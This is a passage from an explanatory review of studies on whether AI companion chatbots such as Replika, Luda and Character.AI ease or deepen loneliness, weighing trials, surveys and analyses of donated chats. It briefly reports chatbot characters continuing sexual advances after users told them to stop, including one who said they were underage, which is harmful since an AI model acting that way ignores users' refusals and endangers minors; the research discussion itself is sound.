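Loneliness fell slightly during a smaller four-week study in South Korea. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, asked 176 university students to talk at least three times a week to Luda Lee, a popular chatbot that plays a 22-year-old student. Their average score on the twenty-item loneliness scale fell from 28.0 at the start to 26.8 after two weeks and 26.4 after four, a total fall of about 0.14 of the initial standard deviation.

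The study had no control group, so this fall could have happened without Luda. The students began with higher scores than the Korean average of 21.5, and people who are unusually lonely when a study starts often return towards their normal level. The study also began in September, near the start of term, when students might have been making friends. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the missing control group, but they still conclude that using the chatbot reduced loneliness.

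The other results were mixed. Social anxiety fell slightly, but depression, general anxiety and stress didn't change significantly. Both negative and positive feelings declined. Students who disclosed more to Luda were less lonely at the end than others who had started out equally lonely. Kim and colleagues suggest encouraging disclosure for this reason, but they measured disclosure only in the last week, and students who were already feeling better may have enjoyed confiding more.

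Poor memory was one of the students' most common complaints about Luda, with 54 mentions, close behind the 59 for its empathy. The paper describes this as more than half of the participants, though 54 would be 31%. Another 17 mentions concerned Luda's inconsistent account of its own life. The researchers didn't report whether the students who complained about its memory became any less lonely than the rest.

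### Five months with severely lonely students

The long trial with the most favourable result involved people who were much lonelier to begin with. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes how Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo randomly divided 120 severely lonely Chinese college students into two groups. One group followed a detailed plan for using Replika. The other had access to the usual psychological support, including counselling and health events, and the researchers encouraged teachers to pay attention to these students' needs.

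The Replika group was significantly less lonely after one, three and five months. These students also had less social anxiety and more confidence in social situations. This is the main evidence against the idea that a chatbot's benefits always fade. The students had a serious problem, and most of the other trials didn't specifically recruit people like them.

Under the plan, students regularly reported their emotions, had deep conversations with Replika, completed psychological assessments and got help with their studies. A regular programme like this might have helped even without a companion chatbot. The other students had services available, but a lonely student may never go to counselling. These students probably also knew they weren't getting the new treatment, which could have affected their answers. Hedrih's account gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how much the students'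 lives changed.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once the comparisons are side by side.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared the chatbot with | Chatbot's memory of earlier conversations | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, one session | A stranger, YouTube or doing nothing | Nothing earlier to remember | Similar relief to talking with a stranger |
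| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | Answering questions | A running summary | Lower straight after talking |
| Li and colleagues, two weeks | A fellow student or a journal | Unclear | No better than a journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano, three weeks | Word games | Replika's ordinary memory | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues, four weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | Not varied | No significant difference |
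| Kim and colleagues, four weeks | Nothing | Often poor | Small fall, cause unknown |
| Lu and Guo, five months | Usual support | Not varied | Lower with Replika |

The timing of the measurement matters. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt moments after a pleasant conversation, whereas the UBC trial measured change over two weeks. Both results can be true of the same person. Ruth might go to bed feeling better after talking to a chatbot but have no more company on Sunday than before. Metko similarly suggests, in a summary of the UBC trial, that AI may suit someone who needs to feel better right away, while human relationships do more for loneliness over time.

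A chatbot also looks better when the alternative is weaker. Sitting alone for 15 minutes made people lonelier, so almost any activity would have compared well with it. The chatbots showed no clear advantage over a journal or a word game, which give people something to do. Somebody deciding how to spend a lonely evening should therefore compare a chatbot with whatever they would otherwise do. A chatbot will probably help for a while if they would otherwise do nothing, but the UBC trial suggests that texting a classmate is the better choice if they have that option.

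Some of the trials were also too small to detect the sort of benefit that the week-long experiment found. A common rule of thumb gives the smallest difference, in standard deviations, that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting:

d ≈ 2.8 × √(2 / n)

Here n is the number of people in each of two equal groups. The UBC trial had about 99 per group, which gives 0.40, and the Replika trial had about 78, which gives 0.45. Adjusting for people's starting scores can make a trial more sensitive than this. But the difference between Jessie's users and the comparison group was only about 0.17, and a trial would need around 540 people per group to detect that reliably. The longer trials are therefore good evidence against a large lasting benefit but weak evidence against a small one.

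The participants differed too. Most of these studies used students or online workers who weren't especially lonely, and people who already have enough company can't gain much from more. Lu and Guo's students had more room to improve. But first-semester students live among hundreds of people who also want friends, so a human partner is unusually easy to provide and unusually likely to help. An 81-year-old who lives alone and can't easily leave the house, like some of the people CareCall phones, has fewer alternatives, so a chatbot could be worth more to her even if it does less than a friend would. None of these experiments was designed to recruit bereaved people, and even the finding about texting a stranger may not hold for Ruth, who misses one particular person.

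## Over months, does a companion add to human contact or replace it?

Few trials last longer than a month, so most of the longer-term evidence comes from people who chose whether to use a chatbot. None of it compares chatbots that remember their users with chatbots that don't. Three explanations could account for much of what researchers have seen.

A companion may add to human contact, as when Ruth talks to hers at eleven at night, while Dan is asleep, and still has lunch with him on Sundays. It may instead replace human contact, if she starts cancelling lunch because the chatbot is less effort. A third possibility is selection, in which lonelier people use chatbots more but the chatbots change little. Ruth has been lonely since March because her sister died, and she might be just as lonely in October without the app.

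| Explanation | Contact with people after chatbot use rises | Loneliness after chatbot use rises |
|---|---|---|
| Supplement | Stays the same or grows | Falls or stays the same |
| Replacement | Falls | Rises, if people are better company |
| Selection | The chatbot doesn't change it | The chatbot doesn't change it, but loneliness tends to come first |

A single survey showing that chatbot users are lonelier than other people fits all three explanations, since lonely people may take up a chatbot that then helps them. Different explanations can also be true of different people, or of Ruth in different months.

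A general decline in human contact wouldn't prove that companions replace it, either. Valeria Pfeifer, a psychologist interviewed in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, analysed sound recordings of daily life from 22 studies. She estimated that people's daily speech fell by 338 words a year between 2005 and 2019, or 28% in total. Large language models can't have caused that drop, because hardly anyone was talking to them then.

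### Following the same people for a year

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed the same adults up to four times over 12 months. According to PsyPost, the 2,149 participants had an average age of 40, and half lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. Each survey asked how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months. Those purposes included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking companionship, which may be why 26% to 30% of people counted as social users, while only 4% of American adults told Pew that they used chatbots for companionship.

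Repeated surveys are useful because they let researchers compare people with themselves. Suppose Ruth and Colin each report how many days a week they use a chatbot and how isolated they feel, from 1 to 7:

| | Survey 1 | Survey 2 | Survey 3 | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's days of use | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Ruth's isolation | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Colin's days of use | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Colin's isolation | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

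Ruth uses the chatbot more than Colin and feels more isolated, but that could be because she has lost her sister. Subtracting each person's own average from their survey answers removes the effect of anything that keeps Ruth lonelier than Colin all year, such as her loss, her temperament or her quiet flat. At the second survey, both were using the chatbot one day a week more than usual, and at the third, both felt one point more isolated than usual.

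A random-intercept cross-lagged panel model applies this idea to a large group and estimates the links in both directions. In simplified form:

Lₜ₊₁ = a × Lₜ + b × Uₜ + error

Uₜ₊₁ = c × Uₜ + d × Lₜ + error

L is how much lonelier than usual a person is at survey t, and U is how much more than usual they are using chatbots. The coefficients a and c measure how much these departures from usual persist to the next survey. If b is positive, people who use chatbots more than usual tend to be lonelier than usual at the next survey, as the replacement explanation predicts. If d is positive, people who are lonelier than usual tend to use chatbots more than usual at the next survey. Under pure selection, b should be about zero.

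Links like these are often small. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* used this kind of model with four surveys of 1,923 Dutch adults aged 55 and over. When someone's social internet use was one standard deviation above their own norm, their predicted loneliness at the next survey, about three or four years later, was 0.07 standard deviations below their norm. Social internet use usually means contacting other people, so this result is weak evidence about chatbots.

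Folk and Dunn also describe their results in terms of change, but the results depended on how they measured loneliness:

| Measure | Did feeling lonelier predict more chatbot use? | Did more chatbot use predict feeling lonelier? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation, from one question | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection, from a broader measure | Yes | No significant link |

Folk told 404 Media that for emotional isolation, the links in the two directions were small and about equal. He thought people might be talking to AI instead of to a person who would have been more rewarding, which would mean AI was replacing human contact. However, both measures concern how people feel, so they can't show whether anyone saw their friends less. A chatbot that crowded out friends should also have reduced people's sense of connection.

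Dunn's explanation is that social connection is more stable and more tied to how people see themselves, so a few months of chatbot use would barely change it. This is plausible, but the evidence of harm still rests on one question in an analysis that Folk and Dunn call exploratory.

Comparing people with themselves also doesn't remove influences that change during the year. Folk and Dunn asked about life events such as moving house, breaking up, starting a relationship or becoming a parent, and found that these weren't followed by more social chatbot use. But suppose Colin loses his daily company when his office closes in May. He starts chatting to an AI in June and feels worse by October as his old colleagues stop calling. The surveys would show chatbot use followed by isolation, even if the chatbot had done him no harm. Folk avoids calling the pattern a spiral for this sort of reason.

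Only 979 people completed all four surveys and another 466 completed three, so about a third answered only once or twice. This dropout could make the results misleading if people who found a good companion, or became very lonely, were more likely to stop answering.

Other studies that followed people over time don't show a consistent harm. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. At a single point in time, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice were lonelier, and this loneliness went with lower wellbeing, but the link did not appear over the six months. The paper suggests that the effects may be short-lived, but the same pattern would appear if lonelier people were more likely to use ChatGPT in these ways. Using ChatGPT for programming did predict lower wellbeing later, but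 loneliness played no role, so a link over time isn't necessarily about companionship.

In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second of three surveys were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness. The researchers could not get a stable solution from a model meant to separate changes within students from differences between them, so the results may partly reflect the kind of student who finds chatbots supportive.

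### What Character.AI users reported

The Stanford study of Character.AI is better known, and its results look worse for companionship. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 adult users in the United States, 237 of whom donated chats containing 464,687 messages. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

Only 11.8% of the participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. But 51% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described the chatbot in their own words, and users sought emotional or social support in about 80% of the donated sessions. Asking people why they use a chatbot may therefore miss a lot of companionship. Counting every affectionate conversation may overstate it, however, because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a Character.AI user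 can role-play a romance without wanting a romantic partner.

The researchers measured wellbeing with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. They then estimated how wellbeing varied with the way people used chatbots:

| What they compared | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing of people whose main use was companionship, compared with other users | −0.48 | −0.70 to −0.25 |
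| Change in that gap as use became more intense | −0.31 | −0.56 to −0.06 |
| Change in that gap as people became more willing to disclose | −0.38 | −0.63 to −0.14 |

These are standardised estimates, so the gap in the first row is about half a standard deviation. The other rows show a wider gap among people who used the chatbot intensely or were willing to tell it personal things. Overall, more intense use was associated with higher wellbeing. That may be partly because the researchers measured intensity with a questionnaire adapted from one that asks Facebook users whether they are proud to use the site, as well as how much they use it.

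*People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, a news summary of an earlier version, presents a nearly identical figure of −0.47 as a correlation. That makes the link sound much stronger than it is. The estimate compares two groups, and only 11.8% of users are in the companionship group. Ignoring the study's other adjustments, the corresponding correlation is roughly:

−0.48 × √(0.118 × 0.882) ≈ −0.15

People who use Character.AI mainly for companionship tend to have lower wellbeing than other users, but this motive only weakly predicts a person's wellbeing score.

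Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) quotes Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the study, as saying that in many cases people feel lonelier engaging with AI. The survey can't show that anyone became lonelier, or that the chatbot was the cause, because all the answers came from one point in time and it didn't measure how lonely people were before. People who already felt low may have gone looking for company.

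The result on self-disclosure has the same problem. Stanford HAI calls it striking, because confiding in other people usually goes with feeling better. Zhang and Zhao suspect that chatbots may respond poorly to emotional messages and can't confide anything real in return. That may be so, but unhappy people also have more painful things to confide. Because of the funeral, Ruth's wellbeing would have been lower in April than the year before, and she would probably have been more willing to talk about her feelings.

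People with fewer friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the platform, but the difference was small. A user whose network was one standard deviation larger than another's was about three percentage points less likely to give that answer (estimate −0.03). Network size, age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform together accounted for only 3.2% of the variation in who gave it. Single people were slightly less likely to give it than people with partners.

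The link with network size also depended on how the researchers identified companionship. It narrowly missed statistical significance when they used people's own descriptions of the relationship, and it did not appear in the donated chats. Far fewer people donated chats, so the researchers could have missed a real difference. Isolated users may also be more willing to say they came for company, even if their chats are much like everyone else's.

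### Reddit users before and after Replika

For *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), researchers at Aalto University in Finland searched old Reddit posts for people who had mentioned using Replika. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the team compared the language of nearly 2,000 of these people in the year before they first mentioned using it with their language in the year after. The team also tracked similar Reddit users for comparison.

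The comparison subtracts the other group's change from the Replika users' change. If signs of loneliness rose from 4% to 7% of posts among Replika users and from 4% to 5% in the other group (invented figures), the Replika users' extra rise would be two percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a pandemic winter.

After people first mentioned Replika, their posts were more often about relationships. Their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison group. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the researchers also interviewed 18 active users of AI companions, and it presents the overall picture as mixed.

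Both institutions describe the study as one of the first causal analyses of long-term effects at this scale. It is stronger than a single survey because its data start before people mentioned the app. But matching can only make people similar in ways that show up on Reddit. Someone whose marriage is ending might download Replika and start posting about loneliness in the same week, while a comparison user whose earlier posts were similar might be happily married.

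It is also uncertain when people started using Replika, since they may have used it for months before mentioning it. And posts are an imperfect measure of loneliness. If talking to Replika made people more willing to admit feeling low, their language would look worse even if they felt no worse. That seems unlikely to explain all of the rise in suicidal language, the most worrying part of the result.

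### Users who are less lonely than other people

Surveys from China and Japan have more favourable results. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou. Of these, 168 went to an AI for company, for reassurance or to express their feelings. These users were less lonely than the others after adjustment for household, health and digital circumstances, and the gap was largest among people with the weakest ties to family and friends.

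| Strength of human ties | Users' loneliness compared with non-users' |
|---|---|
| Lower quartile | −1.61 points |
| Median | −1.14 points |
| Upper quartile | −0.67 points |

The loneliness scale has three questions and usually runs from 3 to 9, so a gap of 1.6 points is large. The benefit, if it is one, shrinks by 0.587 points for every additional five points on the 30-point scale of human ties. At that rate, it would disappear for someone about ten points above average.

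Simple selection does not easily explain this, because if lonely people were more likely to use chatbots, users would be lonelier than non-users. But selection could work the other way among older people, since a curious, energetic 70-year-old is more likely both to try a chatbot and to have had a good week. Chen, Yang and Chang did not draw a random sample, and 39% of their respondents used AI for companionship, compared with 1% of the oldest Americans in Pew's survey. Differences in definition and country explain some of that gap, but the respondents were probably unusual for their age.

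The Japanese survey gives a similar result for adults in general. In *AI companions and subjective well-being*, Nakagomi, Akutsu and colleagues (2026) found that people who used AI companions had higher wellbeing, and that the link was strongest among those who were very lonely, as Liu, Shih and colleagues report. Two surveys in different countries suggest, then, that lonely or poorly connected people may get the most from a companion. Like the Stanford survey, neither can show whether companion use or the difference in wellbeing came first, so dismissing only some of the surveys for that reason would be inconsistent.

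The surveys may also conflict less than they appear to. Zhang and colleagues compared people who wanted companionship from Character.AI with people who used it for other things, whereas Chen, Yang and Chang compared companionship users with people who didn't use AI for company at all. Among the companionship users in Chen, Yang and Chang's survey, each extra point of emotional dependence was associated with 0.75 more points of loneliness (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 1.01), even among people who used AI equally often. So companionship users can be less lonely than non-users on average, even if the more dependent users tend to be lonelier. Dependence may make people lonelier, or lonelier people may depend more on something that helps a little.

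*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) found similar variety among 404 people who used companion chatbots at least weekly. Frequency of use had no significant correlation with loneliness, and session length had no direct link with it once the researchers included other factors. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic use were better predictors of loneliness. The first two are unsurprising, since anxious people with few friends tend to be lonely whether or not they use a chatbot. The full statistical model accounted for about half the variation in loneliness.

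The researchers then used a clustering method to sort users with similar answers into seven profiles. People in one profile were dependent on the chatbot but socially fulfilled, while people in another used it moderately and were lonely. These profiles are a good reason not to judge people by their screen time. But clustering will produce groups from almost any data, and the researchers chose seven partly because the results were easy to interpret, so another sample might not contain the same seven types.

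Many companion users also have plenty of human contact. Liu, Shih and colleagues recruited 666 Chinese adults, largely from online communities for AI companions, where the most absorbed users might be expected to gather. About 45% saw family or friends face to face at least five days a week, while 12% did so zero days a week. These figures can't show whether the 12% used to see more people, but they make it unlikely that companions usually replace human contact entirely. A user could still see a friend every week, though, and no longer tell him anything that matters.

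The clearest evidence of a chatbot adding to human contact comes from people using one to rehearse difficult conversations, rather than for companionship. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the others talked to an AI about an unrelated topic. Those who had practised were more likely to have the real conversation. Rehearsing didn't make them rate it any worse, even though the chatbot was probably nicer to them than the other person would be. Dunn thinks the main benefit was working out how to begin.

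Ruth could use a chatbot in this way to plan a call to her brother. The experiment doesn't show that an ordinary companion has the same effect, because the researchers gave people a specific human conversation to prepare for. After an evening of sympathy from a companion, Ruth might be more ready to call her brother, or she might feel less urge to call him.

### Does a companion widen the gap between connected and isolated people?

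The psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues found a similar pattern in early internet use. In one of their samples, going online predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with little. They called this a "rich get richer" model. Kraut is also one of the researchers on the Stanford study of Character.AI.

Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan apply the idea to chatbots in *How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in September 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), they argue that people with strong ties use a companion to supplement their relationships, for example by rehearsing a hard conversation, while isolated people use one as a substitute. Isolated users then get less practice with real people and may gradually lose social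 skills, which makes human company even harder. The paper offers a framework for existing evidence and doesn't report a new experiment.

The argument contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that isolated people are more likely to turn to a chatbot for company. Folk and Dunn's results support this, since feeling less connected predicted more social use four months later. The small difference by network size among Character.AI users also supports it. SmarterArticles cites a study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% of whom reported loneliness. Thirty of them said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

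SmarterArticles treats this as evidence that the chatbot replaced human contact as well as helping the students, because it gave them support that nobody in their lives was giving. But if nobody was giving that support, the chatbot didn't replace it, and for those thirty students the alternative may have been much worse than a lack of practice at conversation.

The evidence is weak for the other claim, that isolated users fare worse. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford found that people with smaller social networks had lower wellbeing, as earlier research would predict. Using a chatbot for companionship was also associated with lower wellbeing, but they found no evidence that this association varied with network size. Stanford HAI's article gives a different impression by reporting that intense use was associated with poor wellbeing among people with small networks. The surveys in Guangzhou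 and Japan suggest the opposite of the claim, and the five-month trial with severely lonely students also favoured the chatbot.

A companion could still widen the gap if it harmed everyone equally but isolated people used it more. The Stanford estimates give a rough idea of how much. About 15% of people with networks one standard deviation below average would name companionship as their main use, compared with about 9% of people one standard deviation above. Suppose, pessimistically, that companionship use really causes the whole 0.48 drop in wellbeing. The average loss would then be:

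- Small networks: 0.15 × 0.48 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations
- Large networks: 0.09 × 0.48 ≈ 0.04 standard deviations

The gap between the two groups would grow by about 0.03 standard deviations, which is too small to notice. The increase could be larger among people who are far more isolated than the average Character.AI user, or if small losses in social skills accumulate over many years. Nobody has followed companion users long enough to find out whether they lose social skills.

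Researchers know the least about the most isolated people. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help people who are severely lonely. Online surveys seldom reach people such as housebound widows, and a Reddit analysis includes them only if they post there.

A chatbot can also only draw people away from human contact they already have. A widow whose only regular call comes from CareCall has little to lose, so the main risk to her is that her family or the local council will feel less need to visit because she has a chatbot. Ruth has one close friend, whom she meets for lunch once a week. If a chatbot makes those lunches seem like too much trouble, she could lose most of her human company, even though a survey would not have counted her among the most isolated people.

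## When does emotional reliance become harmful, and for whom?

To find out whether Ruth herself is in trouble, someone would have to look at what she says to the chatbot, because averages can't show it. Nguyen and colleagues examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. Their Taxonomy of Relational Risks lists 14 behaviours that may point to emotional overreliance separately from 35 kinds of harm, so the researchers can ask how often the behaviours and harms occur together instead of assuming that they do.

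Three to five annotators read each conversation message by message, and the researchers kept only the labels that most annotators agreed on. They excluded conversations that consisted entirely of storytelling, because a fictional character's emotions are poor evidence about the user.

### Fourteen signs of overreliance

The behaviours fall into three broad groups:

| Group | Behaviour | What it might look like | Conversations (of 114) |
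|---|---|---|---|
| Relating to the AI as a partner | Treating it as a real companion | Calling it a friend, not an app | 58 |
| | Sharing one's private life | Describing parents' fights | 35 |
| | Trusting its personal advice | Asking whether to end a relationship | 22 |
| Relying on it | Depending on it for comfort | Going to it to calm down | 16 |
| | Deferring to it about feelings | Letting it decide whether one's anger is justified | 13 |
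| | Catching its mood | Becoming tearful at its words | 9 |
| | Claiming it is unique | Saying that no human understands as well | 5 |
| | Needing other people less | No longer wanting to talk to friends | 5 |
| | Feeling less alone | Using it to fill a gap in human company | 4 |
| | Making it part of one's identity | Saying it has shaped who one is | 3 |
| | Returning compulsively | Trying to stop and failing | 1 |
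| Distress when something goes wrong | Distress when it breaks its role | Getting angry that it sounds like a stranger | 8 |
| | Distress after conflict | Feeling rejected by a reply | 6 |
| | Distress about losing it | Fearing that an update will change it | 2 |

At least one of these behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%). That is less alarming than it sounds, because in 58 of the 72 the user treated the AI as a companion, which covers showing it affection or asking about its experiences. One person asked a chatbot for stories about its life as a spy. Replika's makers sell it as a friend, so we should expect some users to treat it as one. Behaviours closer to what most people would call overreliance were much rarer. Five conversations contained a sign that the user needed other people less, and one contained a compulsive return.

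The behaviours also took up a small part of most conversations. Among the 72 conversations with any such behaviour, the typical one had four messages that showed it. Overall, the behaviours appeared in 1,243 of the users' 12,726 messages (9.8%), but five conversations accounted for 61% of those 1,243, so a few people were relying on a chatbot very heavily.

### Which behaviours accompanied harm

The annotators found observable harm in 12 conversations, or 10.5%. So at least 60 of the 72 conversations with a sign of overreliance showed no harm. The list of harms has three levels:

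- harm to the individual, such as distress, anger, or loss of confidence or independence
- harm to a relationship with the AI or another person, such as dependency or lost trust
- harm to the person's wider social life, such as isolation or divorce

Negative emotions were the most common harm, with 37 instances, followed by dependency with 19 and anger with 14. One divorce was the only harm to anyone's wider social life. Thirteen of the 35 kinds of harm, including isolation, never appeared. The lack of instances of isolation is weak evidence that nobody became isolated, because a user could stop seeing someone without mentioning it to the chatbot.

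Nguyen and colleagues report how often harm occurred alongside each of the five commonest behaviours. Treating the AI as a companion comes first in their count, but it had far more chances to coincide with harm than the rarer behaviours did. Dividing by the number of times each behaviour appeared gives a different order:

| Behaviour | Times it appeared | Times harm accompanied it | Harm per 100 appearances |
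|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring to the AI about feelings | 87 | 20 | 23 |
| Depending on it for comfort | 178 | 25 | 14 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 21 | 10 |
| Treating it as a real companion | 457 | 27 | 6 |
| Sharing one's private life | 608 | 26 | 4 |

By this rough measure, letting a chatbot judge your feelings is a much worse sign than confiding in it. It would be more worrying that Ruth accepted the chatbot's judgment of her brother than that she told it about the funeral.

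Part of the pattern comes from the definitions, though. "Dependency" counts as a harm, and depending on the AI for comfort counts as a behaviour, so the two are bound to occur together. Leaving dependency out of the harms lowers the rate for deference from 23 to 16 and for comfort from 14 to 8, and deference still ranks first. All these figures come from only 12 people, and a single message could count more than once.

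The researchers also read the 12 conversations closely and concluded that the behaviours mattered more when they occurred alongside dependency, deference, distress, reduced independence or a lack of other support. For example, one woman asked a chatbot for advice about her boyfriend and told it she would hold it responsible if they broke up and everything went badly. She was sad to be confiding in an AI because she felt she had nobody else. When it repeatedly traced her problems to her own emotional patterns, she felt blamed, and she didn't think she had a friend whose second opinion might have softened the criticism.

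Some other cases are harder to call harmful. The same woman felt bad after a conversation made her realise she shouldn't have mocked her boyfriend's interests, but that realisation may have been good for both of them. Another person realised how lonely they had been only after talking to a chatbot. This could be the start of a problem, or it could prompt them to ring someone.

Replika harmed one man who showed little sign of relying on it long-term. He told it that his wife had cheated on him, and it asked his name. He was already heartbroken, and now felt that it wasn't listening either.

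### How well language models spot the signs

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models could find the behaviours, since a company can't pay people to read every conversation and few users would want it to. They ran three models on their own computers, so the chats stayed private. They gave each model a message, with up to five messages before and after it for context, and used it to check whether a particular behaviour was present.

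The researchers scored the models with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that really show the behaviour, and recall, the share of real cases that the model flags. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one setup met the researchers' standard, which included an F1 of 0.70 or more. The best scores were 0.93 for deference, 0.78 for depending on the AI for comfort and 0.70 for treating it as a companion. Each is the highest from up to 24 setups, so chance probably raised the scores slightly.

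No setup detected any examples of users needing other people less or returning compulsively. The test included only six examples of these two behaviours combined, so it is weak evidence of what a model could learn to detect. But these behaviours are the closest to substitution and compulsion, and a company monitoring for overreliance would very much want to catch them.

The scores would also look worse in an ordinary app. The researchers tested the models on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour, but only about 1.4% of users' messages in the whole collection showed dependence on the AI for comfort. The best detector for that behaviour had a recall of 0.775 and a precision of 0.793. This implies that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the messages that didn't show it. In 10,000 ordinary messages, that would give:

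- real cases flagged: 140 × 0.775 ≈ 108
- false alarms: 9,860 × 0.05 ≈ 500

Fewer than one flag in five would be correct. That estimate is probably too low, because half of the test's negative examples were deliberately difficult ones that showed some other sign of overreliance. If all the false alarms came from such messages, a little over half of the flags would be correct. Either way, a single flag would be a poor reason to interrupt Ruth's evening.

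People who agreed to donate their conversations may have less to hide than people who refused. Many of the records were also too short to show reliance growing. Among the 63 people whose files had usable dates, half had a history covering about two and a half hours or less. The study can't establish that any behaviour caused harm, or even preceded it.

### What teenagers describe

Everyone in that study was an adult. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied younger users through Reddit posts in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. They collected 895,600 posts from 260 communities and searched them for words related to attachment, distress and overuse. GPT-4o-mini then flagged posts as probably written by someone aged 13 to 17 and extracted relevant quotations. The final collection had 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Software grouped quotations with similar meanings,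 and the researchers organized the groups into 53 topics and seven broader themes.

Nobody verified the writers' ages. The model identified teenage writers by a stated age or by mentions of parents, teachers and exams, so it could easily have included a 19-year-old who lives at home. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those it labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have kept.

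Many of the accounts describe benefits. One user tried out different pronouns with a chatbot because it felt less awkward than trying them with a person. Another practised romantic conversations and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. For some, the chatbot was available when their parents weren't and an appointment was weeks away.

The harms were often ordinary too. One user gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another kept choosing the chatbot over revising when exams were close. A third user's grades alone wouldn't have revealed a problem. They did well in several hard classes but felt no happiness about it, because they were still thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke.

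Other harms didn't depend on reliance. Some users said characters kept making sexual advances after being told to stop, and one said this continued even after the user had said they were underage.

Namvarpour and colleagues use three features to explain why a chatbot can feel like a partner in a relationship. It has a responsive present, because it answers what the user has just said. It seems to have a shared past, because it refers to or continues earlier conversations. And it appears to be a social other, with a stable name, personality and feelings. A character in a novel can have a rich personality but can't answer a reader, while ELIZA could answer but had no lasting history with anyone.

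Together, the three features produce what the researchers call perceived reciprocity, the sense that the relationship goes both ways. Users can have this sense without believing that the chatbot has feelings. One teenager felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real". Telling this user that the chatbot was artificial would have helped very little.

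A chatbot's memory gives it a shared past with the user, and users worked hard to maintain that past. They wrote biographies for their characters, corrected forgotten details, saved prompts and copied old conversations into new accounts. One user kept reminding a character of things it continued to forget. This effort might increase attachment, since people often value what they have worked on, though the study can't show that it does. Another user sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat.

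The researchers didn't compare chatbots with and without memory, so the three features are a proposed explanation of how attachment forms, not a measured cause. We also can't tell from the posts how common any of this is. The search gave extra weight to combinations such as attachment and distress, and the instructions for choosing quotations prioritized dependence and difficulty stopping, so people with problems will be overrepresented.

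*Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England. Only 2.7% used chatbots for this purpose, far below the American figures, and nearly all of those who did also sought help elsewhere. About two thirds still wanted more support, so the chatbot and their other sources of help often weren't enough.

### Who is more at risk

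Liu and colleagues surveyed 666 Chinese adults and measured several possible risk factors together, including how human-like people found their chatbot. They also measured how far talking to it satisfied three needs that many psychologists consider basic: acting as one chooses, feeling connected and feeling capable. The survey didn't measure whether these needs went unmet in the rest of people's lives, so it can't show that the chatbot was making up for something they lacked elsewhere.

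Both factors went with stronger emotional dependence. Among people who were alike on the other measures, a chatbot that seemed one standard deviation more human-like went with 0.385 standard deviations more dependence. The figure for satisfied needs was 0.317. People who found the chatbot more human-like also got more satisfaction from it, which gives an indirect link of:

0.569 × 0.317 ≈ 0.180

This could be because human-likeness makes a chatbot satisfying and that satisfaction makes it hard to give up. It could equally be because people who depend on a chatbot come to see it as more human. The questions about human-likeness and dependence also overlap. One human-likeness statement is that the chatbot seems to truly care, and one dependence statement is that it really understands the user. A user who is fond of the chatbot is likely to agree with both.

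Loneliness had almost no link with dependence once the researchers accounted for the other two factors (0.016, not statistically significant). But having needs satisfied seemed riskier for lonelier people. Each additional standard deviation of satisfied needs went with 0.23 standard deviations more dependence among people one standard deviation less lonely than average, and 0.41 more among people one standard deviation lonelier than average.

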